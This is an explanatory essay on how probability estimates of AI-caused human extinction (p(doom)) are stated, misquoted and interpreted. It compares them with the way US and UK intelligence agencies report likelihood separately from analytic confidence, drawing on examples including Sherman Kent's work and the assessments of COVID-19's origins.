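# Likelihood and confidence in estimates of human extinction from AI

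## What a "10 percent" chance of AI extinction says and leaves out

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal name for the probability a person gives that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. AI researchers and members of the online rationalist community used the term for years before it spread to the press in 2023, when several prominent scientists began to warn of the risk. Estimates range from close to zero to above 99 percent. Each is a likelihood, meaning how probable the event is, and hardly any come with an account of how well founded the judgment is. Intelligence services report the two separately when they brief governments.

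These numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on the social network X that he had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the post had more than 150 million views within two days.

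Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems act in line with human goals and values (alignment science), replied the same day. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes the reply at length. Hubinger said Coxon was correct, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put his estimate at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how such a system would cause human extinction.

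People reacted to the number in very different ways. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many saw either a communications gaffe or fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon answered the marketing charge by saying he had left the company two months before his equity vested. That clears him of a motive but has no bearing on Hubinger, who still worked there. Within about a day, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* ran a joke below its headline that the odds were slightly worse than the New York Jets' chance of reaching the playoffs. In the same period, the radio station Gaydio reported that the British politician Darren Jones had cited Hubinger's comments in a letter to Andy Burnham, now prime minister, calling for a multinational treaty on AI.

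Axios explained the gap by saying that inside a lab, a 10 percent p(doom) "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". Outside, people hear a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Axios is probably right about some speakers, but nothing in Hubinger's post confirms its reading. The explanation also conflates two things a researcher might mean, which a listener who hears only "10 percent" cannot tell apart. The researcher might believe that the chance really is about one in ten, but be unsure of that judgment. Or the researcher might mean only that nobody can rule extinction out, and choose 10 percent because it sounds like a small number that still deserves attention.

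### The event, the deadline and the conditions

Before judging how good an estimate is, a listener needs to know which event it refers to, the date by which that event would happen, and what the speaker is assuming.

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, pointed out that some people use "doom" to mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The last two can happen without extinction. AI systems could take over the world's institutions and leave most people alive, and an engineered pandemic could kill billions without ending the species. Someone who counts all of these outcomes as doom will give a higher number than someone who counts only extinction, even if the two agree about everything that is going to happen. The definition also has to cover the cause. If a terrorist group makes a pathogen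 with a chatbot's help, it is not obvious whether AI caused the deaths. Hubinger defined the event more clearly than most. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and thinks complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, still credited Hubinger with being clear, because "kill all humans" is hard to misread.

The deadline affects the probability more than people tend to expect. For a fixed event, a later deadline can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) asked four leading AI models for the probability of a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause. The median forecast was 0.01 percent within 12 months, 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. Whether or not these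 forecasts are accurate, extending the deadline from 12 months to 2100 raised the median for the same event more than a thousandfold.

A condition is something the speaker assumes. Suppose a researcher believes there is a 40 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, and a 25 percent chance that it kills everyone if they do. Ignoring other ways AI could cause extinction, the overall chance is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10 percent. The researcher can truthfully give either "25 percent" or "10 percent" as an estimate, but if the condition is left out when the numbers are repeated, the researcher will seem to have changed their mind. Milder conditions also change the estimate. When the institute had each model assume that AI capabilities would advance faster over the next six months than the model's own central forecast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose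 by a factor of 1.42.

By these standards Hubinger's estimate is fairly well specified, but it has two gaps. First, he named no condition. The figure most naturally reads as the overall risk, taking into account whatever companies and governments may yet do to prevent extinction. But the next sentence of the post is about the missing plan for alignment, so a reader could reasonably take the figure as the risk if nothing improves. Second, ">10%" is only a lower bound, and someone who believes 11 percent or 60 percent could write it. Most people who repeated the figure treated it as the estimate itself.

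### How the estimates changed in retelling

Hubinger's deadline was "within the next decade", which, counted from September 2026, ends in September 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted those words but a few lines later described the claim as a greater than 10 percent chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and deadline, although the article attributes the number correctly. Coxon gave no percentage in his sentence about the end of the decade. He wrote that people in the industry believe AI *could* kill everyone by then, which is a claim about what they think is possible.

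This probably happened because Hubinger opened by calling Coxon correct, and because "the decade" resembles "the next decade". The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) uses both phrases for the same estimate within a few lines.

The slip is not a small one. Assume, for the sake of the arithmetic, that the risk is equal in every year. A 10 percent chance over ten years is then about 1.05 percent a year. The end of 2030 is about 4.3 years from Hubinger's post, so the chance by that date comes to

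1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4 percent.

Conversely, if the risk is equal each year, someone who believes in a 10 percent chance by the end of 2030 should also believe in a chance of about 22 percent by September 2036. So moving the deadline from 2036 to 2030 while keeping the 10 percent figure roughly doubles the claimed yearly risk. The risk is surely not equal each year, though. Hubinger considers present models fairly safe, which suggests that more of the risk lies in later years, but he also thinks self-improvement is arriving faster than Anthropic had expected, which suggests that the risk comes sooner. He gave no figure for 2030, and nobody can work one out from what he wrote.

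News reports can also add conditions to an estimate. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces both posts in full, but its opening sentence gives a flat 10 percent and adds "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger did not state. This condition makes the estimate sound more reasonable, but it also changes its meaning. If the figure applied only to a world without safeguards, the overall chance would be lower, because safeguards may arrive.

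The best-known number from Anthropic before Hubinger's came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its reported meaning has shifted more. Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, asked Amodei for his p(doom) at a conference in Washington in September 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". He gave no deadline and did not mention extinction. Axios described the question in two ways. It told its readers that p(doom) means the probability that AI destroys humanity, but its post on X, reproduced in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, gave the question as how likely it is that AI "ends in disaster".

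Reporters interpreted "badly" in different ways. TechRadar took it to cover threats to societal systems and serious misuse of AI alongside existential risks, while Windows Central wrote of a 25 percent chance of "AI dooming us all". A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that Amodei had estimated a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and linked to the Axios article as its source. In his answer there, Amodei mentioned neither extinction nor the next few decades. The institute specializes in this kind of question and gives its own definition of catastrophe, with a death toll and date, in the same post, so its lapse shows how easily people add such details to someone else's estimate.

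Amodei's wording suggests he meant something broader than extinction. His two figures, 25 and 75 percent, add up to 100, which leaves no room for a middling outcome, so "badly" presumably includes many outcomes short of everyone dying. If so, his estimate for extinction is below 25 percent, but he has not said how far below. Online lists of p(doom) values put his 25 percent in the same column as Hubinger's figure, and a reader who uses them to rank the two men by pessimism is comparing answers to different questions.

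### What kind of number this is

Careful quotation would fix these problems, but the estimate would still not be a measurement. Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly a person believes something and need not come from counting how often it has happened before. One way to define such a probability is through choices. Someone who gives an event a 10 percent chance should not care whether they win a prize if the event happens or if they draw the one red ball from a bag of ten. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that when the number comes from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, most people assume it is an expert estimate with data behind it.

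Most everyday percentages are based on data from a reference class, a set of similar past cases from which one can calculate a frequency. Shendruk gives the examples of rain, which forecasters predict using physics and long weather records, and plane crashes, for which there is a century of safety data. The Jets' playoff odds also have a reference class, since football has had many seasons. Human extinction by AI has none, and Shendruk concludes that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". That fairly describes where many of these numbers come from, but people disagree about whether it is a reason to stop quoting them.

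Without a reference class, people usually judge a forecast by the forecaster's record. Calibration is how closely the probabilities someone states match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10 percent will occur. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single forecast of 10 percent is compatible with the event happening or not happening. If the event were extinction, nobody would be left to check. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions, typically about politics or economics over the coming months, and their calibration on those questions can be checked. It is much harder to know how well that calibration carries over to an unprecedented event decades away, and surveys that ask superforecasters and AI experts about extinction have the same problem.

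Hubinger gave the audience only a number, but a speaker can also say how reliable the number is. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, put the risk at between 10 and 20 percent in August 2026, as Scribner reported, and told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess".

Suppose two people each put the unconditional chance that AI kills all humans by September 2036 at exactly 10 percent. One is a researcher who has studied the question for years, has good evidence about how advanced systems behave and what could stop them, has listened to the strongest objections, and started with a different estimate. The other is a dinner guest who had not thought about the question until someone asked, felt that extinction was unlikely but not absurd, and picked a round number. Both would accept the same bet at the same odds. A newspaper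 that prints "10 percent" beside each name quotes both correctly, but its readers need more than the number to tell which estimate came from study and which was a guess.

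## How intelligence services separate likelihood from confidence

A US intelligence analyst briefing a president on either the researcher's estimate or the dinner guest's would describe the likelihood in the same words, but would then have to explain how far to trust the estimate. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets this rule in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive requires analysts to explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgment.

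### The US and UK rules

ODNI offers two sets of seven terms for likelihood and gives each pair of terms a percentage range. Analysts should keep to one set, and those who mix them must add a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a comparable seven-step scale, the Probability Yardstick.

| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
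|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| likely / probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
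| very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The two scales differ in places. A 40 percent chance, for example, is "unlikely" on the US scale but a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale. The UK ranges also have gaps between them, so an analyst who believes the chance is 8 percent, or exactly 50 percent, has to round to find a term. This probably does little harm, because the ranges are approximate. British analysts use words instead of numbers because most of their judgments do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would look more precise than it is.

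Both scales are too coarse near zero for a subject like extinction. The US scale starts at 1 percent, so it has no term for the 0.01 percent chance that AI models gave for a catastrophe within 12 months. The UK scale's term for that is "remote chance", which also covers an event 500 times as probable. The difference affects few decisions about a foreign government, but it might affect decisions about a risk to everyone alive.

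ODNI's directive gives analysts less help with confidence than with likelihood. It mentions "high confidence" as an example of a confidence level but doesn't define any of the levels. Analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of source material, and on how well they understand the topic. They should name the causes of their uncertainty, such as old or missing information, and explain how far the judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should also list indicators that would make them more or less uncertain if observed.

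US Intelligence Community Directive 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The hypothetical sentence "We have low confidence that a coup is likely" could mean that the analysts lean towards expecting a coup but have weak evidence, or that they doubt there will be one. Using separate sentences shows the reader which way the analysts lean and why they might be wrong: "A coup is likely this year. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it depends on one source whose access we cannot check."

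The British system gives analysts more guidance on how to arrive at a confidence level. Alongside the Yardstick, the UK government uses Analytical Confidence Ratings of high, moderate or low. Analysts choose a rating using a standard evaluation tool with three categories. "Information Base" covers the information and sources behind the assessment, "Analytical Rigour" covers how the analysts examined that information, and "Complexity & Volatility" covers how the subject itself affects the assessment, for instance because the situation is changing fast. A supporting statement then gives the specific source of the remaining uncertainty, its effect on the judgment and, where appropriate, what would increase confidence.

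The UK guidance adds that confidence can explain a judgment's "susceptibility" to change, particularly when the judgment concerns the future. ODNI has nothing as explicit, although its indicators serve a similar purpose. Susceptibility to change may be the most useful thing a confidence rating can convey to someone deciding whether to act now or wait. Two events can both be judged "unlikely" today even though a single report next week could overturn one judgment and hardly anything could shift the other.

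A companion document, the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), addresses what the probability refers to. (PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office sets standards for British analysts.) It requires judgments that evidence could prove wrong, each with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. Dario Amodei's 25 percent would fail the timeframe requirement. Neither British document repeats the American ban on combining likelihood and confidence in one sentence.

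### From one scale to two

The likelihood scale came first, and it grew out of a misunderstanding. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". A few days later, as Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

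Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to fix this with a table. They first took 11 phrases and assigned odds to each, but this drew finer distinctions than the evidence could support. For the second version, they started with the numbers and used only five steps, from "almost certainly not" at about 7 percent to "almost certain" at about 93 percent. Many colleagues ignored the table or laughed at it. Kent called his more serious opponents "poets"; one of them thought he was giving language a bogus precision. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published in the same journal issue as Kent's essay, reported a survey that did find much disagreement about what the terms meant, although there was general agreement about "probable".

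Kent also noticed that a correct label can mislead. He wrote that a 30 percent chance of something important is highly significant, but an analyst who follows the table must call it "improbable", which sounds far more dismissive than intended. The problem is worse at 10 percent, which both modern scales put a step below "unlikely".

Kent's system had no separate scale for confidence, but it let analysts decline to give odds. When an important event was neither certain nor impossible and the evidence supported no odds, they should call it "possible", with no adjective. Someone who means only that nobody can rule out extinction from AI would, in Kent's vocabulary, call it possible and give no percentage. Kent knew this was hard in practice, because officials who heard that something was impossible to estimate would ask what the analysts were paid for, or threaten to go to people who knew less.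 AI researchers who say they have no p(doom) presumably face similar, if politer, pressure.

Even when analysts gave odds, readers had no sure way to tell how much evidence was behind them. In Kent's opening example, a briefing officer says that a new airfield is "almost certainly" military, having seen that every aircraft on it is military. The officer then says that the other side will "probably" lengthen the runways, which is a guess from the logic of the situation, made with almost no evidence. "Probably" correctly signals lower odds than "almost certainly", but readers can't tell from it that the second judgment rests on much less evidence.

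Analysts had used the word "confidence" since at least the 1950s, but mostly for the margin of error around an estimated number, such as Soviet economic production. Readers at the Pentagon pressed them to say more. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) quotes a Defense Department official who complained in 1974 that readers had "an uneasy feeling" about unqualified conclusions. The official wanted either the evidence, so that readers could judge for themselves, or a clear statement of the analyst's uncertainty. The article's title comes from Lt. Gen. Samuel Wilson, later director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), who thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, his analysts could too.

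In January 1976, DIA began a trial of printing both a percentage and a letter in some of its reports. The percentage was the probability that a judgment was valid. The letter was the analyst's confidence in the source material: A for high, B for medium and C for low. After the trial, DIA asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied. A majority liked the percentages, but there was "little enthusiasm" for the letters. That July, DIA extended the percentages to every major judgment in its short notices and dropped the letters.

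This was the closest thing to a test of the two-part format at the time, and the results counted against including a confidence rating. But the evidence is weak, because only 17 percent of the readers replied and the letter grades covered only the sources, not the reasoning or assumptions that analysts now also consider. A reader might find a grade for sources useless and still want to know how sound the whole judgment is.

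The percentages did not last either. DIA used them until at least August 1977, and probably in some form for about two more years. Marchio says they ended largely because the officials who had pushed for them left. Several analysts had also warned that a percentage could make a hunch look more precise than it was. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the notices, said that the agency had not consistently tracked how accurate its judgments were. Without that record, nobody could check whether the analysts were calibrated, so the numbers were open to much the same objection as p(doom) is today.

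US intelligence agencies began using confidence levels regularly only after they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the agencies' joint view, attached confidence levels to its judgments about these weapons without explaining what the levels meant. The United States invaded Iraq the next year and found no such weapons. Congress responded to this failure and to the September 11 attacks with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which required checks on whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty or confidence. In March 2005, a presidential commission on the weapons failure found that analysts had not adequately stated the basis for their most critical judgments or the assumptions behind them.

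Soon afterwards, the National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates, began to print an explanatory box in them, which Marchio reproduces. High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality, or that the nature of the issue allows a solid judgment, though the judgment may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, too fragmented for solid inferences, or from a source that analysts have serious concerns about. The box also kept Kent's provision for cases where analysts could not assess the likelihood at all, but changed the word they would use to "might".

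The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required analysts across the agencies to state and explain their level of confidence. It did not define confidence, so agencies wrote their own criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also counted the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was deceiving them. As a result, "moderate confidence" could mean different things at different agencies. Kent had found the same problem half a century earlier with "serious possibility", a phrase used to express likelihood.

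Senior readers complained that the statements were confusing. In June 2013, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance that distinguished the likelihood of an event from the analyst's degree of conviction, which he said mainly reflected trust in the sources. Council products and material in the President's Daily Brief had to give the two in separate statements, though other offices could still decide whether to use confidence levels. In January 2015, ODNI wrote the separation into the directive, which banned analysts from combining a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

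### Doubts inside the agencies

After the ban, working groups and a contractor kept looking for better methods, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, which teaches US intelligence officers, argued in a 2019 paper released in 2024 that it was time to think seriously about refining or replacing confidence levels. They found that agencies still defined and used the levels differently, and seemed to default to "moderate" in most reports.

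If most reports carry the same confidence label, readers learn very little from it. Analysts would probably drift towards "moderate" because "high" looks bad if they turn out to be wrong, and "low" makes readers ask why the judgment was published. If AI researchers started to attach confidence levels to their estimates of extinction, they might well drift towards a convenient label too, but theirs could be "low", which protects a forecaster from almost any criticism.

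The researchers laid out four options. The agencies could *reinforce* confidence levels by keeping the concept and writing one clear definition for everyone, preferably after a trial that was allowed to fail. That would work only if the concept was sound, and the researchers suspected it was not, partly because confidence levels depend on largely the same factors as likelihood. The agencies could instead *refine* the levels by breaking the concept down and rebuilding it. The researchers suggested that intelligence work had adopted a tool from statistics without its formulas, and that nobody had made clear how analysts should get from the information to a level without them. The agencies could also *replace* confidence levels with some other measure of uncertainty, or *do nothing*. The researchers did not pick an option and asked readers for their views.

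ODNI has so far come closest to doing nothing, at least in the directive. Amendments since 2015 cover annual training and an ombuds office for complaints about analysis, but the directive still doesn't define the confidence levels. The British system of 2025 looks more like a mixture of reinforcing and refining, with one evaluation tool, named categories and a written explanation for each rating. This should help reduce inconsistency between agencies, but it is less clear that it would stop a cautious analyst from choosing "moderate".

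### Low confidence in practice: the origin of COVID-19

ODNI's August 2021 *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID 19 Origins* reports that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought, with low confidence, that the first human infection most likely came from an infected animal. One agency thought, with moderate confidence, that it most likely came from a laboratory incident, probably at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Analysts at three others could not settle on either explanation without more information.

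The summary gives reasons for each view. Analysts who favoured an animal origin pointed to the many ways such an infection could happen and to Chinese officials' lack of foreknowledge of the virus, while those who favoured a laboratory origin pointed to how risky work on coronaviruses is. The summary attributes much of the disagreement to how agencies weighed intelligence reports against scientific publications, and it describes evidence that could change the assessments, such as proof that a Wuhan laboratory had the virus or a close relative of it before the outbreak. But the published reason for the one moderate-confidence judgment is no more detailed than the reasons for the low-confidence ones, so an outsider cannot tell why it was given higher confidence.

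ODNI also broke its own rule against putting a likelihood term and a confidence level in the same sentence. According to the summary, most agencies assessed "with low confidence" that the virus "probably was not genetically engineered". "Probably" is the term for 55 to 80 percent. A hurried reader could think the agencies doubted that the virus was natural, when they leaned towards thinking it was, although on weak evidence.

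According to a 2023 update quoted by Alpha News, the CIA could not determine the origin of COVID-19 because both theories "rely on significant assumptions or face challenges with conflicting reporting". On 25 January 2025, the CIA announced that it assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. It added that both remained plausible and that it would continue to evaluate new information. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* reported that the change came from fresh analysis of existing intelligence, not from new intelligence.

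If a research-related origin and a natural one are the only two possibilities, "more likely" means a probability above 50 percent, but the CIA did not indicate whether its analysts believed it was something like 52 percent or something like 80. Its statement is the reverse of Evan Hubinger's post about AI, which gave a likelihood but no confidence level.

Many people dropped the confidence level anyway. FOX 5 DC's *CIA says lab leak favored as likely COVID origin* (2025) includes it in the article but not in the headline. The Daily Mail also dropped the likelihood, telling readers that the CIA "now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", which the fact-checkers at Science Feedback rated a misrepresentation. Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, fairly described the CIA as concluding that a lab leak was the most plausible explanation, but he added that the most important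 thing now was "to make China pay for unleashing a plague on the world". He was treating the question as closed, though a government might have grounds to act on a finding that is only more likely than not and poorly supported. China's embassy said that the CIA report had no credibility.

The label "low confidence" also doesn't show what is wrong with the evidence. CBS News explained it as a sign that the evidence was "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory". More information would help if the evidence was deficient but might not if it was contradictory, and the CIA did not say in its public statement which problem it had. A British-style supporting statement would have included that information.

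Critics of the agency offered their own explanations. In May 2026, James Erdman, a CIA operations officer, testified that the agency's analysts had concluded several times between 2021 and 2023 that a lab leak was the likely origin, and that managers had overridden them. According to Erdman's account in The Washington Times (2026), CIA officials were weighing a public statement on 12 August 2021 that the virus had come from a laboratory, but had changed their minds by 17 August. Senator Rand Paul told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that the Biden administration had ordered the 2025 assessment so that departing officials could claim there was nothing left to find. A CIA spokesperson called the testimony "dishonest political theater", and Erdman acknowledged finding no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. Whoever is right, an outsider cannot tell from the word "low" whether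 the evidence was thin or the analysts and their managers disagreed about it.

By then, parts of the government had stopped expressing doubt. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". In June 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released nearly 400 pages of records through ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which states the virus's "lab-leak origins" as fact and gives no confidence level. (Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious diseases institute, has denied wrongdoing.) The accompanying statement in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) said the work in Wuhan was "now widely viewed" as the source of the leak. Directive 203 probably does not cover press releases, since they are not analytic products, but most readers will not know this when the same office publishes both.

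The records themselves were more cautious, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*. They included a May 2020 report in which analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory placed "equal weight" on three scenarios: a modified virus that leaked from a laboratory, a natural virus that leaked from one, and natural emergence. The report did not conclude that a leak had happened. "Equal weight" could mean equal probability, which would make the chance of some kind of laboratory leak two in three, or "likely" on both the US and UK scales. It could also mean only that the analysts could not dismiss any of the three, which would imply no odds. South Asian Herald noted that even after the release, the agencies had issued no new consensus on where the virus came from.

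## What analytic confidence measures

A single label, such as the CIA's "low confidence" about the origin of COVID-19, can cover several problems. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and Richard Zeckhauser, a political economist at Harvard, think analysts should report them separately. Their paper, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, defines confidence much as the official definitions do, as how far an analyst believes they have a sound basis for a probability. They object that official guidelines list factors without explaining why a decision-maker should care about them. Some guidelines include the number of sources, for example, but a single source can be enough if it settles the question, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction.

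"Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making" divides confidence into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information. All three depend on second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which probability the evidence supports. Two analysts may both say "10 percent" even though one thinks no other reading of the evidence makes sense and the other thinks 2 percent and 30 percent are also defensible.

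### Three parts that can vary separately

*Reliability* is how little a judgment depends on what the analyst believed before looking at the case. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a doctor who tells a patient that they very probably don't have a rare disease, only because few people have it. A second doctor might reach the same low probability after running many tests. Suppose the first doctor has no access to those tests, the second has no more to run, and other doctors would agree with both estimates. Then the two estimates differ only in the reliability of the evidence behind them.

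This definition is a little unfair to the first doctor. If good medical records show how rare the disease is, and the doctor knows nothing else about the patient, the estimate is well founded. Someone estimating the chance of extinction from AI has no such records, so relying on a prior belief is a bigger problem.

The *range of reasonable opinion* is how many different probabilities an informed person could defend. Climate scientists estimate rises in temperature or sea level with detailed simulations, which leave little room for their prior beliefs, but different models and data sets can give substantially different answers. Two such estimates could come from equally rigorous simulations, with neither going to improve before a government has to act. If the simulations agree closely on one estimate and disagree widely on the other, the estimates differ only in the range of reasonable opinion.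 The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already asks its authors to describe the quality of the evidence and the extent of expert agreement separately.

Averaging two estimates hides the reason they differ, which can be as useful to know as the size of the difference. While the US government was deciding whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95 percent, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60 percent. When President Obama asked why, Morell explained that the counterterrorism officials trusted their methods because of recent successes, while he had become wary of circumstantial evidence after working on the assessments of Iraq's weapons.

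*Responsiveness* is how far the analyst expects the probability to move if someone gathers the information that is obtainable in practice. Friedman and Zeckhauser's example is again the hunt for bin Laden. In autumn 2010, Obama asked officials to look for other ways of learning who lived in the compound. By the following spring they had run out of feasible methods and still had no conclusive identification. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that responsiveness was the only major element of uncertainty that had changed, and that this change was decisive. Their account is probably too simple, because some of the methods had produced valuable information in the meantime. But the case shows that an estimate can become less likely to move even though the question remains unsettled.

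Responsiveness differs from the other two parts because it depends on how much time and money people will spend on finding out more. Oddly, Friedman and Zeckhauser say that highly speculative questions, such as whether the United States and China will go to war by 2030, often allow the most confident estimates in this sense, since more study is unlikely to change anyone's view in time. By the same standard, a casual guess about extinction would deserve high confidence on responsiveness, though not necessarily on the other two parts, if nobody could do useful research before the deadline.

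The computer scientist Judea Pearl had raised a problem for this view decades earlier in a 1987 workshop paper, *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013). In his example, a patient arrives at a specialist clinic with a 10 percent chance of gastric cancer, based on how common the disease is among people referred there. The specialist asks many questions and ends up at 10 percent again. The estimate is now firmer, because further questions are unlikely to change it much.

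Now suppose that another patient refuses to answer any questions. The specialist can be sure that questioning won't change the estimate for this patient either, but it would be strange to call it as well founded as the first patient's. Pearl concludes that confidence depends on the range of possible facts about the patient that would change the estimate, whether or not anyone can find them out.

Pearl seems right about how well founded an estimate is, and Friedman and Zeckhauser are right that someone deciding whether to wait needs to know what they can learn by waiting. An analyst can report both by naming the facts that would change the estimate and saying whether anyone is likely to discover them in time.

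### Do people use the distinctions?

The three parts would have little practical use if officials ignored them or analysts couldn't tell them apart. Friedman and Zeckhauser ran an experiment to test each possibility.

In August 2016 they surveyed 223 national security professionals at the US National War College, with a response rate of 88 percent. About a third were civilians, and the rest were military officers, some from outside the United States. Each person read three scenarios, about a raid to rescue hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist, and a restriction on air travel in response to a reported plot. The wording varied at random. In the hostage scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in the building at either 60 or 75 percent. The analysts had either little or a lot of reliable evidence, disagreed minimally or significantly, and either did or did not think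 that further investigation could substantially change their assessment. The participants then rated four statements on a seven-point scale, about whether to approve the action, whether to gather more information first, whether acting would be ethically problematic, and whether it would be hard to defend in public.

All three parts affected the answers, even after accounting for probability. Raising the stated probability by 15 percentage points increased support for acting by 0.82 points. Less disagreement among the analysts increased support by 0.39 points, and lower responsiveness increased it by 0.27. More reliable evidence increased it by 0.25, though this effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Responsiveness had the largest effect on willingness to delay acting in order to gather more information. Participants who read that the assessment was unlikely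 to change were 0.59 points less willing to delay, a slightly larger effect than that of the 15-percentage-point rise in probability.

The pattern of the answers suggests that participants were responding to the meaning of phrases such as "little reliable evidence", and not only becoming more cautious because the wording was discouraging. Responsiveness had its largest effect on willingness to wait, as it logically should, and almost none on whether the action seemed ethical. Participants also combined responsiveness sensibly with agreement among the analysts. If the analysts' view could still change, participants wanted to wait whether or not the analysts disagreed. If it was unlikely to change, they were much more willing to act when the analysts agreed.

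*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* reports effects pooled across the experiment's three scenarios, so its results don't show whether officials treat confidence differently when the probability is low. The air travel scenario is the closest of the three to a typical p(doom). According to the paper's supplement, it gave the plot a 10 or 25 percent chance of being real.

For the second experiment, Friedman and Zeckhauser recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person estimated probabilities for ten of 20 political questions, including whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 presidential election. For each estimate, they rated how well they could defend it with reliable information, how much reasonable people could disagree with it, and how much more study could change it.

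Respondents gave all three parts the same score only 17 percent of the time. The differences were also consistent from question to question, which is hard to explain if people were answering carelessly. On Clinton's chances, for example, respondents tended to report unusually good evidence and little prospect of changing their minds, but also unusually wide room for reasonable disagreement. This shows that people without training can answer the three questions differently, but not that their answers were accurate, because the experiment didn't check whether the estimates they called changeable did change when they studied the subject further.

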